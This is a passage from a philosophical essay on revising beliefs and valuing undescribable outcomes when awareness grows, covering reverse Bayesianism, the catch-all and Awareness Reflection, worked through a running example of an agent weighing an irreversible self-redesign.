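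A defender of the rule can say that the change in these stories happens in two steps. First you become aware of the party, and the old ratio stays the same. Then you reconsider what the visit shows, and ordinary learning changes the ratio. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step unmotivated, because nothing new has happened that you could learn from. The defender's description seems coherent, since people sometimes see old evidence differently once they have a new explanation for it. But the rule still fails as a guide to choice, because you have to act on your final probabilities, and the ratio between them has changed on either description.

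Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is probably no general rule for revising beliefs when awareness grows. They keep a restricted version of reverse Bayesianism, for discoveries that do not favour one old possibility over another. For instance, learning that your landlord might sell your flat gives you no evidence about whether the new neighbours will be noisy. They admit that this version follows logically from its own conditions, so it describes when the ratios between old probabilities will stay the same but adds no further requirement.

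It still gives a self-modifier something to check. Suppose an agent put the odds of the hoped-for result against disappointment at seven to three, based on reports from agents that had been through milder changes. It now discovers that such changes can damage an agent's ability to notice its own mistakes. This makes the reports of success less trustworthy, while the reports of disappointment remain about as reliable as before. The hoped-for result should therefore lose a larger fraction of its probability than disappointment does.

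### Why the usual arguments settle so little

Bayesians defend conditionalisation by arguing that anyone who updates differently will make worse choices or have less accurate beliefs. Pettigrew examined what six of these arguments imply about awareness growth. The arguments fall into three pairs, each with one version about choices and one about accuracy.

| Method of argument | Result when awareness grows |
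|---|---|
| Compare updating plans by their expected value | No constraint |
| Exclude plans that are certain to do worse than some alternative | Present probabilities must be an average of the possible later ones |
| Choose new probabilities by their expected value according to the present ones | Refinement: keep the old probabilities. Expansion: no constraint |

The first method fails because an agent can't calculate the expected value of an updating plan without knowing what it would learn in each state. An agent waiting for evidence, such as a test result, can list the possible results in advance. But it can't list the new possibilities it might discover, because it would have to think of them first, and then it would already have discovered them.

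The second method produces only a weak constraint. Suppose you give 1/2 to Jan's being on the left and 1/2 to her being on the right. You plan to lower the probability of left to 5/12 if you discover a distinction within the left, and to raise it to 7/12 if you discover one within the right. There is no apparent reason for either change, but they average out to 1/2, so the plan satisfies the constraint. Whatever you do after a discovery, someone could make it fit the constraint by inventing a compensating response to a discovery you never made.

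Pettigrew thinks the third method is too strict. It holds that if you have gained no evidence, a refinement should leave your probabilities unchanged, because judged by your present probabilities, those same probabilities are the best to have. He gives a case in which changing them seems reasonable. You know nothing about Jan and give 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative. Then you learn that liberals divide into two schools, ordoliberals and classical liberals. You might now want to give each of the four positions 1/4, as you would have done had you known about them all from the beginning. The probability that Jan is some kind of liberal then rises from 1/3 to 1/2, which changes its ratio to the probabilities of centrist and conservative.

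Pettigrew rightly claims only that this response is permissible. It would be a poor general policy, because someone who always spreads probability evenly over the positions she can name will get a different answer each time she names another. An agent that assessed a redesign this way could make success look unlikely just by thinking of many ways to fail.

His explanation of why the arguments conflict is more useful than the example. He argues that an agent's old probabilities should constrain its new ones only as long as it still sees the world through them. Illness or grief can make people step back from what they believed, and so can a new idea. A new idea tends to do this when someone realises that she would have started from different probabilities had she known of the new possibility all along. Usually this affects only some of her probabilities. Learning about leftists may make you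 doubt your view of Jan's politics, but not your estimate of how many white rhinos are left in the wild.

A radical redesign may be an exception, because a discovery about how the agent's own mind works, or could come to work, may affect its trust in its memory, its reasoning and its reading of past evidence. Even its beliefs about white rhinos depend on these. Pettigrew offers no rule for when an agent should stop relying on its old probabilities, because he regards this as a question about what people do rather than what they ought to do. The lack of a rule is a serious gap for an agent about to do something irreversible.

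An expansion does give the agent one reason to adjust its probabilities. Suppose you still give 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative after realising that Jan might be a leftist. You would then pay £1 for each of three bets, one on each of those three positions, with a winning bet returning £3. You would break even if Jan held any of the three and lose £3 if she were a leftist, so you could lose money but never gain any. To avoid this, you have to give the new possibility some probability. The agent in the running case never faced this risk because it had kept 0.20 for outcomes it could not describe.

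### Splitting the catch-all

Many philosophers think awareness growth requires a change to orthodox Bayesianism, which holds that the space of possibilities is fixed and that conditionalisation is the only rule for learning. To leave room for discoveries, orthodox Bayesians must reserve some probability for a catch-all, the hypothesis that some possibility not yet conceived is true. Their critics say that nobody can sensibly give a probability to a statement whose content she does not know.

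De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that a person can know a lot about a catch-all without knowing what it contains. Suppose someone receives a wrapped book and can think of only two kinds, novels and poetry collections. If they know the giver loves experimental literature, they can infer that the book is probably something else. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may likewise be confident that no one has yet formulated the true one. A possibility can also be clear but hard to assess. The person with the book knows what novels and poems are, but may have no idea which the giver prefers.

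De Canson treats every discovery as a refinement, like splitting the "??" column. When the person learns about short stories, "something else" splits and the rest of the list stays the same. De Canson compares awareness growth to becoming more discerning, since the person can now tell apart possibilities they used to lump together.

De Canson addresses how to represent a discovery, not how far probabilities should move, but her account suggests a default for the running case. The 0.20 for "??" would split, perhaps into 0.10 for the aimless result and 0.10 for whatever is still undescribed, and the other outcomes would stay at 0.56 and 0.24. In the earlier calculation, those outcomes fell to 0.525 and 0.225 because the agent concluded that it was missing more than it had thought and raised the total for everything outside its original list from 0.20 to 0.25. Reverse Bayesianism permits both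 responses, and so does Karni and Vierø's 2017 model of expected discoveries, in which the probability of undescribed outcomes can rise or fall.

The default is attractive because it requires the agent to justify any further change. Finding one unforeseen result might justify expecting more of them if the agent had believed its list was nearly complete. It might instead justify expecting fewer if the agent thinks it has now found the main thing it was missing.

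The account is less useful for an agent that is wrongly certain its list of possibilities is complete, because that agent has no catch-all to split. De Canson replies that orthodox Bayesianism already has a well-known difficulty with people who are mistaken about what is possible, and that awareness growth adds nothing to it. That may be enough to defend the theory, but it gives little help to an overconfident agent choosing a redesign. For that agent, the theory implies only that it should not have been certain its list was complete.

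### Switching to another forecast

If a discovery can undermine an agent's old probabilities, the agent would benefit from having others ready. Schipper's short preliminary note *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (2025) proposes a procedure for this. He thinks reverse Bayesianism is plausible for ordinary discoveries but less so for transformative ones, and asks why an agent should keep the ratios between its old probabilities once the list of possibilities behind them has turned out to be defective.

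In Schipper's model the agent has several possible sets of probabilities, called priors, and a degree of confidence in each. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the priors and decide how much confidence each deserves.
2. Act on the one that deserves the most.
3. After a discovery, extend every prior to the new possibilities by reverse Bayesianism, and divide the confidence in each prior among its possible extensions.
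4. Act on the extension that now has the most confidence.

The last step can make the agent switch forecasts in a surprising way. Suppose it has 90% confidence in a forecast that makes the hoped-for result more likely than the disappointing one by seven to three, and 10% confidence in a gloomier forecast that reverses those odds. It acts on the first, then discovers the aimless result. Reverse Bayesianism does not fix the probability of this new outcome, so a forecast can have many extensions. If the favoured forecast has ten equally credible extensions, each gets 9%. If the gloomier forecast has only one, that extension keeps the full 10%, and the agent acts on it instead. If this extension leaves 0.75 for the two old outcomes, the hoped-for result gets 0.225 and the disappointing one 0.525. Together they contribute 33.75 to the redesign's expected utility, compared with 48.75 if the same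 0.75 were divided according to the favoured forecast.

To an observer, this agent would appear to have abandoned reverse Bayesianism, although it applied the rule to every forecast it had. But its reason for switching is poor. The agent still has 90% confidence in the first forecast overall, and it follows the gloomy one only because it acts on a single extension instead of averaging them all. Schipper himself says that picking the most likely candidate gives the procedure "a non-Bayesian flavor". An agent that averaged the two forecasts would put the odds at 66 to 34, close to where it began.

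Preparing a rival forecast in advance is still worthwhile. An agent that has written one down, along with what would make it credible, has an alternative when a discovery discredits its preferred forecast. It would be safer for the agent to switch based on how well each forecast fits the discovery than on how many ways each can be extended.

### What people do when an urn changes

Becker and colleagues tested whether people follow reverse Bayesianism when something unforeseen happens. In the first experiment in their working paper, an urn held 60 balls, 24 marked with a prize of 80 tokens (€4) and 36 with a prize of 190 tokens (€9.50). Participants did not know the proportions. They watched 20 draws with replacement, then estimated the chance of each prize and named the lowest price at which they would sell a gamble on the urn.

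The experimenters then revealed a second urn and added its contents to the first. The new prize was high for some participants and low for others. The experimenters had warned some participants that new prizes might be added, and told others only that the urn contained "two and only two prizes". Everyone then gave new estimates and prices. The original balls were still there, so the true ratio between the old prizes was still 24 to 36.

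Participants' estimates fitted reverse Bayesianism well in both conditions. Before the surprise, participants on average gave zero probability to any prize they had not seen, even with the warning. Afterward, those who had received the warning began to allow for further unseen prizes. The warned participants also asked higher prices for the gamble throughout, which Becker and colleagues interpret as hope rather than fear. That optimism may not carry over to redesigning oneself, since every ball in the urn carried a prize and the worst surprise was a small prize.

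In the second experiment, participants drew coloured marbles without knowing which colours were possible. Their estimates again tended to follow the rule, even though they made well-known mistakes in ordinary Bayesian updating. They expected fewer new colours as they drew more marbles, but after 30 draws about a third still expected a colour they had not seen.

The published version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), adds that participants did not systematically depart from reverse Bayesianism when the new world contained elements of the old one. But when a different system might have replaced the old one entirely, they eventually gave up their model of the old world and adopted a completely different one.

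These results are about mild surprises. Becker and colleagues say that a truly unforeseeable event is virtually impossible to create in a laboratory. They call the new prizes in the first experiment "reasonably unforeseeable" and the new colours in the second "reasonably foreseeable". A ball with a new number on it requires no new concept. The experiments also show what people do, which is not always what they should do. In the first experiment people did what they should, because anyone who knows that the original balls are still in the urn has good reason to keep the ratio between them.

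### Is a redesign a change of regime?

An agent deciding whether reverse Bayesianism applies to a redesign needs to know whether anything in its situation corresponds to the original balls.

If the agent discovers a side effect of the redesign before undergoing it, the evidence for its old forecast may be as good as before. A person considering brain stimulation who learns that it can cause insomnia need not revise the odds that it will improve her concentration, unless the insomnia bears on them. In such cases, the rule is a sensible default, and she can add the new outcome to those she already considered.

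At other times the discovery casts doubt on the forecast itself. Suppose an AI system predicts how its successor will behave from a record of small changes to its own design, and then realises that a large enough change could give the successor concepts that no earlier version had. The record of small changes now seems unrepresentative of large ones. The system has no good reason to preserve the ratios between probabilities that it took from that record, and scaling all the probabilities down by the same factor would give it false confidence in those ratios. This kind of discovery seems more likely the more radical the redesign is, though even a very large change could leave parts of the old forecast intact.

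Discoveries that the agent makes after the redesign are harder still to fit into Karni and Vierø's theory. Their derivation assumes that the agent's attitude to risks among the old consequences stays the same. Schipper reports that he and a colleague tested this assumption in 2017 and could not reject it, but the discoveries in their tests were only additional outcomes in lotteries. A redesign that changes the agent's values is likely to violate the assumption. The present agent values the hoped-for result at 80 and the disappointing one at 30, and its successor might reverse the two. The successor could keep the old ratio of probabilities as a rule about belief alone, which is how Steele and Stefánsson state the rule, but the argument from consistent choices would no longer support doing so. If the successor does not divide outcomes into hoped-for and disappointing ones, it may have no old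 ratio to keep.

The participants who faced a possible change of regime gave up their old model only after they had seen more of the new world. An agent could learn in the same way by trying a reversible change several times. If the redesign is irreversible, however, the agent sees only one result, and sees it too late to help it decide whether to go ahead.

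## Putting a value on an outcome that cannot be described

The agent in the running case cannot settle its choice by revising probabilities alone. It also needs a value for the outcome it cannot describe, called the value of the unknown, or u. Karni and Vierø, who derived reverse Bayesianism, later showed how an agent's choices could reveal this value, even though all the agent knows about the outcome is that it isn't on the list.

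### Bets on "none of the above"

In *Awareness of unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2017) add a consequence called "none of the above", written x, to the agent's list. It may stand for one consequence the agent has not thought of, for many, or for none. They build the states as before, so two acts and two known consequences now give nine states. The agent can fully describe four of them, and in the other five at least one act leads to x.

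Karni and Vierø work only from choices, so every option they offer the agent must be one that somebody could deliver. Somebody could keep a promise to hand over whatever new outcome turns up, if one does, but not a promise to hand over an unknown outcome if the redesign disappoints, because a disappointing redesign reveals nothing new. They therefore allow the unknown outcome, x, as a prize only in states where someone discovers it, so no option in their model gives x for certain.

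Two comparisons then give the two numbers. To find the probability, the agent compares two ways to win the same prize. In one, it wins only if the redesign has one of the results on its list, and the other is a lottery. If the agent is indifferent between them when the lottery's chance of winning is 0.80, it gives a probability of 0.20 to a result that is not on the list.

The value of the unknown outcome, u, can be found by supposing that it has occurred and asking whether the agent would swap it for a lottery between the hoped-for result (80) and the disappointing one (30). If the agent is indifferent when the chance of the hoped-for result is 0.4, then u is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50. An agent that thinks the unknown outcome is worse than the disappointing result would swap it even for a certainty of that result, so the lottery must instead be between the unknown outcome and the hoped-for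 result. If the agent is indifferent between this lottery and the disappointing result when the chance of the hoped-for result is 4/9, then 4/9 × 80 + 5/9 × u = 30, and u is −10.

Karni and Vierø prove that if an agent's preferences meet seven conditions, it ranks acts as though it had one probability for each state and one value for the unknown:

V(f) = P(c₁) × u(c₁) + … + P(cₙ) × u(cₙ) + P(x) × u

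Here c₁ to cₙ are the known consequences, and each P is the probability that act f leads to that consequence. Most of the conditions are versions of the usual ones for expected utility. The important addition is separability, which requires that the agent's ranking of prizes in the states where something unknown occurs not depend on what it would receive in the other states. Without this condition, the agent might value the unknown at 50 under one act and at −10 under another.

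Karni and Vierø interpret u as an attitude toward the unknown. If two agents agree about everything else, the one with the higher u is more excited by it and the other is more afraid. A value of −10 is low because it is 40 below the disappointing result, not because it is negative.

### The route to India

In a 2014 draft of the paper, Karni and Vierø illustrate the theory with a voyage from Spain to India. The familiar route goes around the Cape of Good Hope, and the captain is sure that it ends either in India or at the bottom of the ocean. Nobody has tried sailing west, so that route might also lead to something she cannot describe. Her certainty about the Cape rules out three of the nine states and leaves six:

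| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cape | arrive | sink | arrive | sink | arrive | sink |
| West | arrive | arrive | sink | sink | unknown | unknown |

Write A for the value of arriving, S for the value of sinking and p₁ to p₆ for the probabilities of the states. The two routes are then worth:

Cape = (p₁ + p₃ + p₅) × A + (p₂ + p₄ + p₆) × S

West = (p₁ + p₂) × A + (p₃ + p₄) × S + (p₅ + p₆) × u

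Karni and Vierø show that the captain prefers the Cape if she values the unknown less than arriving in India and p₃ is at least p₂ + p₆. The second condition means that the Cape ship arriving while the western ship sinks is at least as likely as the Cape ship sinking while the western ship stays afloat.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and an example with invented numbers shows more directly what the choice depends on. Let reaching India be worth 100 and sinking 0. The Cape route has a 0.8 chance of arriving and a 0.2 chance of sinking. The western route has a 0.5 chance of arriving, a 0.2 chance of sinking and a 0.3 chance of an unknown outcome, whose value is u. The expected value is 80 for the Cape route and 50 + 0.3u for the western route, so the captain should sail west only if she values the unknown outcome at more than 100. The risk of sinking is the same on both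 routes, so going west replaces a 0.3 chance of reaching India with a 0.3 chance of the unknown outcome. Columbus sailed west and reached the Caribbean instead of India.

In a later manuscript, Karni and Vierø replace the voyage with a choice between an old medicine and a newly approved one that did better in trials. They use the example to show how an observer could tell that someone is allowing for the unknown. A patient might bet that the new medicine is more likely to succeed and still take the old one. Her bet and her choice would conflict if she had only success and failure in mind. They are consistent if she also fears side effects she cannot describe and thinks the new medicine is more likely to cause them.

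### The break-even value

In the running case, the two describable outcomes contribute 52 to the redesign's expected utility, so the redesign is worth 52 + 0.2u. Staying is worth 50, so the redesign is better if u is above −10 and worse if u is below it.

The agent can therefore choose without knowing u exactly, because it only has to judge whether u is above or below −10. That threshold is 60 below the value of staying, whereas success is 30 above it. So staying is the better choice only if the unknown outcome is at least twice as far below the agent's present life as success is above it.

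The threshold depends heavily on q, the probability of the unknown outcome. If the odds of the hoped-for result against disappointment stay at seven to three, the redesign is worth 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 = 65 on average when nothing unknown happens. Its overall value is 65 × (1 − q) + q × u, which exceeds 50 when u is above 65 − 15/q.

| Probability of the unknown (q) | The redesign is better if u is above |
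|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1,435 |
| 0.05 | −235 |
| 0.10 | −85 |
| 0.20 | −10 |
| 0.30 | 15 |
| 0.50 | 35 |

When q is small, staying is justified only if u is catastrophically low. As q approaches 1, the threshold approaches 50, the value of staying. The middle of the table is difficult for an agent with only a rough estimate of q. If the agent can only place q between 0.10 and 0.30, the threshold could be anywhere from −85 to 15, and even a fairly firm view about u might not be enough to decide.

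Discoveries also move the threshold. Karni and Vierø allow a discovery to shrink an agent's sense of ignorance, enlarge it or leave it unchanged. They measure that sense by the probability the agent assigns to outcomes it still cannot describe. When explorers found new regions of the Earth, fewer were left to find. The discovery of the structure of DNA answered some questions but raised so many others that people could reasonably conclude they knew less than they had thought. An agent whose sense of ignorance shrinks is less willing to bet that something unforeseen will happen.

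If the sense of ignorance stays the same or grows, the probability of the newly discovered outcome must come entirely from the outcomes that were already describable, whose probabilities all fall by the same fraction. If the sense of ignorance shrinks, at least some of the probability comes from the catch-all. The 2014 draft adds that an agent whose sense of ignorance never shrinks must think there will always be more to discover.

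Suppose the agent discovers the aimless result and values it at 20. In the earlier calculation, the aimless result received a probability of 0.10 and the catch-all fell from 0.20 to 0.15. The redesign is then worth 48.75 + 2 + 0.15u, and the threshold for u is −5. But the agent might instead conclude from the discovery that it understands redesigns poorly, and raise the catch-all to 0.30. The old outcomes then share 0.60 and contribute 39, so the redesign is worth 39 + 2 + 0.3u and the threshold rises to 30. The unknown would now have to be better than disappointment for the redesign to be worth choosing. Most of the difference comes from what the agent infers about its remaining ignorance, since the aimless result has the same probability and value in both calculations.

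### When surprises are worth seeking

In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø use a similar number in a model of an agent that acts repeatedly and learns about causes. In this model, a surprise is an observation that none of the agent's theories can explain. In their example, a colonial governor in India paid a bounty for dead cobras. People began breeding cobras for the money, some escaped, and the number of snakes rose. The governor had to abandon his theory of how the bounty worked, and under his new theory the best action was to cancel the bounty.

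An agent that knows it might be surprised gives each action a its own chance of surprise, ξ(a), and gives a surprise the value v\*. The value of an action is then:

V(a) = ξ(a) × v\* + (1 − ξ(a)) × K(a)

K(a) is the value the agent expects from the action if nothing surprising happens, which is the immediate payoff plus the discounted value of choosing well afterwards. The formula averages K(a) and the value of a surprise, weighted by how likely a surprise is. The agent uses the same formula for later choices, after revising the chances of surprise based on what it has seen.

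A higher chance of surprise makes an action more attractive only if v\* is greater than K(a). Halpern, Piermont and Vierø conclude that agents will seek surprises only when the options they understand are worth little. Suppose v\* is 60, and an experimental action has a 0.2 chance of surprise and is otherwise worth 40. Its value is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 44. An agent should try the action if its best safe alternative is worth 36, but not if that alternative is worth 50.

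The redesign in the running case differs from this kind of experiment because its foreseeable results are worth 65 on average, which is already more than staying. If v\* is between −10 and 65, the chance of surprise lowers the redesign's value, but not enough to rule it out.

The model gives every action its own chance of surprise, so it can also correct the running case's simplifying assumption that the outcome of staying is certain. If staying has a 0.05 chance of surprise, it is worth 47.5 + 0.05v\*, while the redesign is still worth 52 + 0.2v\*, and the threshold falls from −10 to −30. Even a small chance that the present life will go wrong in some unimagined way weakens the case for staying.

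In the model, an agent that avoids surprises can also remain wrong forever. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø imagine a tribe that prays before every dawn because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. Its members never skip a day, so every sunrise fits their belief. Similarly, an agent that always refuses to change its design never sees evidence that could correct its fear of change if that fear is mistaken.

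Carrying v\* over to an irreversible redesign is risky because v\* covers everything that follows a surprise, including the better choices the agent makes once it has a better theory. The governor could cancel his bounty, but an agent that has irreversibly changed itself may learn that the change was a mistake and be unable to act on it, or may no longer care. An agent that bases v\* on past surprises it could recover from will probably set the number too high.

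### Can the number guide a choice?

Both models need a value for the unknown, and neither supplies one. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø describe v\* as the agent's "best guess" but do not say how to make it. Karni and Vierø's proof derives u from the agent's indifference between the unknown and a lottery over known outcomes. But an agent that is still deliberating may have no such indifference yet, because it needs u to work out what it would choose.

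A defender can answer that an easier choice can inform a harder one. Suppose the agent was once offered a milder change, with a 0.10 chance of the unknown outcome and a 0.90 chance of foreseeable results worth 58 on average, and is sure it was right to refuse. Refusing makes sense only if 0.9 × 58 + 0.1u is less than 50, so u must be below −22. Accepting the redesign requires u to be above −10, so the agent cannot consistently accept it. People reason similarly when they use small gambles to work out how much risk they can tolerate.

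This gives real guidance, but only to an agent that is already sure about some choice involving the unknown. The theorem assumes that the agent can compare any two options in the model. If the agent has no idea whether it would swap the unknown for a given lottery, that assumption fails and the theorem does not apply. The agent could force itself to answer, but u would then be no better founded than that answer.

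How an agent could justify a value for u depends on what u measures. Karni and Vierø connect it with the fear or excitement that the unknown arouses. A person's fear may be a good reason to avoid a frightening experience, but it is weak evidence about how a redesign will turn out. Vierø (2021) extends the theory to many periods in *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* and offers a second interpretation, in which u can be the average value the agent expects undiscovered consequences to have. An expectation can be well or badly supported, so on this interpretation the agent could at least look for evidence.

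Evidence about the chance of a surprise is easier to use than evidence about its value. Karni and Vierø mention a rule from the mathematician Augustus De Morgan for the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. After N observations of t different kinds, the chance is 1/(N + t + 1). An agent that has observed 17 modifications and seen two kinds of result would put the chance of a new kind at 1/20. With no comparable modifications to go on, the rule gives 1, because the first observation must be of a new kind. Even when the rule gives a sensible probability, it doesn't estimate how good or bad the new result would be.

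Steele and Stefánsson take an agent's basic ends as given, so they do not fill this gap with a theory of what is worth wanting. They propose that an agent's current valuation should match the one it expects to have once it is more aware. A rule of caution would instead assume that surprises are bad. Both proposals add something that the agent's present preferences do not contain.

The objection therefore shows that the theorem cannot supply u. It is weaker against the break-even calculation, which uses only the probabilities and the values of the known outcomes. An agent with no opinion about u can still learn that its choice depends on whether u is below −10, and can look for reasons to think it is or isn't.

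### One number for many unknowns

The catch-all in the running case might cover both a life far better than anything the agent has imagined and one far worse than death. This range alone is not a problem for an expected utility maximiser. If the unknown outcome is equally likely to be worth 100 or −120, its average value is −10, and the agent should treat it the same as a certain outcome worth −10. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case will object, but its objection applies to expected utility in general.

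A single number is harder to defend when the unknowns come from different sources. The unforeseen effects of staying might be illnesses or griefs that differ from familiar ones mainly in their details, while those of the redesign might include the loss of whatever makes the agent care about anything. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø use the same v\* for every action, and the threshold of −30 depended on that assumption. If surprises while staying were worth 20 on average, staying would be worth 47.5 + 1 = 48.5, and the redesign would be the better choice only if its own surprises were worth more than −17.5 on average.

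Vierø makes the assumption explicit in a condition called "Unknowns are Unknowns". The agent must assign the same value to every outcome it cannot yet describe, whenever and however it might discover that outcome. She imposes the condition partly to keep the problem manageable. With two acts and one known consequence, there are 4 possible histories after one period, 38 after two and 618 after three. An ordinary decision tree that began with 4 branches would have 64 after three periods. She also argues that an agent with no information about the unknowns has no basis for telling them apart.

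Another of her conditions keeps u fixed whatever the agent discovers. An agent whose last three surprises were all disasters may then expect more surprises, but it isn't allowed to lower its estimate of how good they will be. Vierø calls this perhaps the most controversial of her assumptions. She defends it by arguing that a bad discovery doesn't exhaust the bad possibilities, and that an agent that knows nothing about how good undiscovered outcomes tend to be can reasonably keep its outlook. But three disasters give the agent some information about this. If all three followed changes to its own values, it would be unreasonable for it not to lower its estimate for a fourth such change.

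The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, whose approach Karni and Vierø contrast with their own, use two unknown consequences, one better than anything familiar and one worse. The agent ranks acts open to good surprises above acts open to none, and puts acts open to bad surprises below both. An agent that put the redesign in the last group would refuse it however good its foreseeable results were. The model assigns no probability to surprises, so the agent couldn't take into account that a bad one was very unlikely. Two kinds of unknown are more realistic than one, but this way of ranking acts is too crude for the running case, where the difference between a 0.01 and a 0.30 chance matters a great deal.

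A more natural fix is to give each source of surprise its own value. De Canson's point that people can know a good deal about a catch-all without knowing its contents supports this, since an agent usually knows at least which act a surprise would come from. But the agent can then no longer apply a value inferred from an easy choice to a hard one. Its refusal of the milder change showed that u was below −22 for the surprises that change might bring. If a radical redesign brings surprises of another kind, the agent can infer nothing about their value from that refusal and needs separate grounds for deciding whether they are worse than −10.

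## Deferring to the agent one would become

An agent that cannot describe an outcome now may still expect to understand it later, and it can ask what it would think of the outcome then. Steele and Stefánsson base their reply to Paul on this question. They treat a life-changing choice as a case of awareness growth, but they think a person can still make it rationally, because if she expects to discover new possibilities, she can also have expectations about how much she will like them.

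They treat Karni and Vierø's reading of u as a last resort. That reading takes u to be a general attitude to the unknown, so the agent values little more than its own reaction to being surprised. They consider this inadequate because a redesign would bring much more than surprise.

### Awareness Reflection

Steele and Stefánsson advise the agent to ask how someone with its own beliefs and preferences, but greater awareness, would judge the outcome. They turn this advice into a principle called Awareness Reflection:

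v(f(E) | v⁺) = v⁺(f(E))

Here f is an option, E is an event (possibly the catch-all), and f(E) is the outcome of choosing f if E is true. The agent's present valuation is v, and v⁺ is a valuation it might have later if its awareness grew and nothing else about it changed. The vertical bar means "supposing that". If the agent supposes that greater awareness alone will lead it to value an outcome at 70, it should, on that supposition, value the outcome at 70 now.

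An agent seldom knows which valuation it will come to have, so it has to average over the candidates:

v(f(E)) = P(v₁⁺) × v₁⁺(f(E)) + … + P(vₙ⁺) × vₙ⁺(f(E))

This second formula follows from the first with the help of a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which makes the value of a prospect the average of its values in the different cases it covers. The derivation needs four conditions:

- The agent is sure that its awareness will grow and that nothing else about it will change.
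- It can already entertain every valuation it might come to have, and exactly one of them will turn out to be its own.
- It expects the probabilities of the events to stay as they are.
- It does not care, for its own sake, which valuation it ends up with.

The agent must also put its present and later values on the same scale. In the running example, it can do this if its more aware self would still assign 80 to the hoped-for result and 30 to the disappointing one, because those two values fix the scale's zero and unit.

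The condition about entertaining future valuations is easier to meet than it sounds, because a valuation of the unknown outcome is only a number. Suppose the agent thinks its more aware self is equally likely to value that outcome at 150 or at −250. Then u is 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × (−250) = −50. The redesign is worth 52 + 0.20 × (−50) = 42, which is less than 50, so the agent should stay as it is. The redesign would be the better choice only if the agent thought the valuation of 150 was more than 60% likely.

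The condition about probabilities can change what the agent should do. Suppose greater awareness would raise the unknown outcome's probability to 0.30 if it showed the outcome to be bad, and lower it to 0.10 if it showed the outcome to be good. The average is still 0.20, but the outcome's contribution to the redesign is 0.5 × 0.10 × 150 + 0.5 × 0.30 × (−250) = −30, so the redesign is worth only 22. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would be worth 62 and the agent should go ahead. Steele and Stefánsson's more general formula handles such cases by averaging the products of value and probability instead of the values alone. Both formulas assume that the outcome gives no evidence about which valuation the agent will have, which is doubtful when the outcome is a new mind.

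The agent still needs a basis for its numbers. Steele and Stefánsson suggest observing similar people who are already more aware, and looking at how surprises turned out in similar decisions. Grant and Quiggin proposed this kind of inference from past surprises for interventions in the environment, where they thought the unexpected was always bad. Steele and Stefánsson want narrower comparisons. Someone changing career, for instance, might conclude that surprises in such decisions are sometimes moderately good and sometimes moderately bad. This is sensible for careers, but an unprecedented redesign has no similar past cases to learn from, so the figures of 150 and −250 would be guesses.

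### Why trust a more aware self?

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson ask why you would not trust someone exactly like you but more aware. Their formal argument, which applies to beliefs, is that an agent who refuses such trust will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose.

Suppose an agent thinks there is an even chance that greater awareness will leave it 40% confident that the redesign will work. Supposing that this happens, it should now be 40% confident too. Instead, on that supposition, it is 60% confident. A bookmaker offers it three bets, each at a price it considers fair:

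| Price | What the bet pays |
|---|---|
| 30 | 100 if the agent becomes 40% confident and the redesign works |
| 30 | 60 if the agent does not become 40% confident |
| 10 | 20 if the agent becomes 40% confident |

The agent pays 70 in total. If it does not become 40% confident that the redesign will work, it collects 60 and loses 10. If it does, it collects 20, and the bookmaker then offers it 40 for a promise to pay 100 if the redesign works. The agent accepts because that price is fair at 40% confidence. The promise cancels the first bet whether or not the redesign works, so the agent has again received 60 and lost 10.

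Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that no such bets are available against an agent whose preferences violate the principle. They argue instead that if such an agent wants the redesign now, but expects to prefer staying as it is once it understands more, it would give up something of value to make backing out impossible, and so to act on less information. They contrast this with a father of toddlers who has a vasectomy while he still remembers the sleepless nights. He also binds his later self, but reasonably, because he has a vivid memory that his later self will have lost.

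In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) doubts that being exploitable makes an agent irrational. The agent may never meet a bookmaker with the right bets, and other attitudes would do worse in other situations. He thinks an argument that averages over all the bets an agent might face can still show that beliefs should obey the laws of probability. He finds no similar argument for changing preferences, because there is no fixed set of values by which to score the results.

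His objection weakens the argument from wasted money but does not answer the original question, since the agent has no reason to distrust a self that differs from the present one only in being more aware. The principle therefore depends on the condition that nothing else changes, and Steele and Stefánsson themselves say that the principle may rarely apply.

### When the change produces the approval

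A radical redesign would probably break that clause. Suppose it made the agent content with anything. Afterwards the agent would assign a value of 150 to a flourishing life, a ruined one or an eternity in an empty room. Its approval would be evidence that the redesign had gone well only if it would have withheld that approval had things gone badly, and this agent would report 150 in either case.

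A milder version of the problem is common. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. She would much rather wait. Yet if she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she did not wait. She would be just as glad of a child conceived later, so she cannot use her later gladness to decide.

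The same difficulty affects a test that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed for government "nudges", which steer people's choices without removing any options. The test is whether the people nudged would afterwards judge themselves better off. Paul and Sunstein (2025) accept in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test may have no single answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy either way.

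Requiring the agent's approval both before and after the change does not solve the problem. Pettigrew imagines someone who values becoming a parent at 128 and staying childless at 120. If he becomes a parent, he will value that life at 12 and the childless one at 8. He prefers parenthood at both times, but he ends up with a life he values at 12 when he could have had one he valued at 120. Pettigrew concludes that we should compare how much each possible future self values the life it actually has. This rule counts against parenthood in this case, but used alone it would also favor a change that made the agent content with anything.

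### Choosing a judge

Suppose now the agent knows that a version of itself that understood the undescribed outcome but kept its present ends would value that outcome at −250, and that the redesigned agent would value it at 150. Both agree with the present agent about everything else.

| Whose values count | Unknown outcome | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Present ends, greater awareness | −250 | 2 |
| Three quarters present ends, one quarter redesigned agent | −150 | 22 |
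| Equal weight to both | −50 | 42 |
| Redesigned agent alone | 150 | 82 |

Equal weights give −50, the same figure as before, but it now reflects a disagreement between two judges whose views the agent knows. Earlier it reflected the agent's uncertainty about what one trustworthy judge would think.

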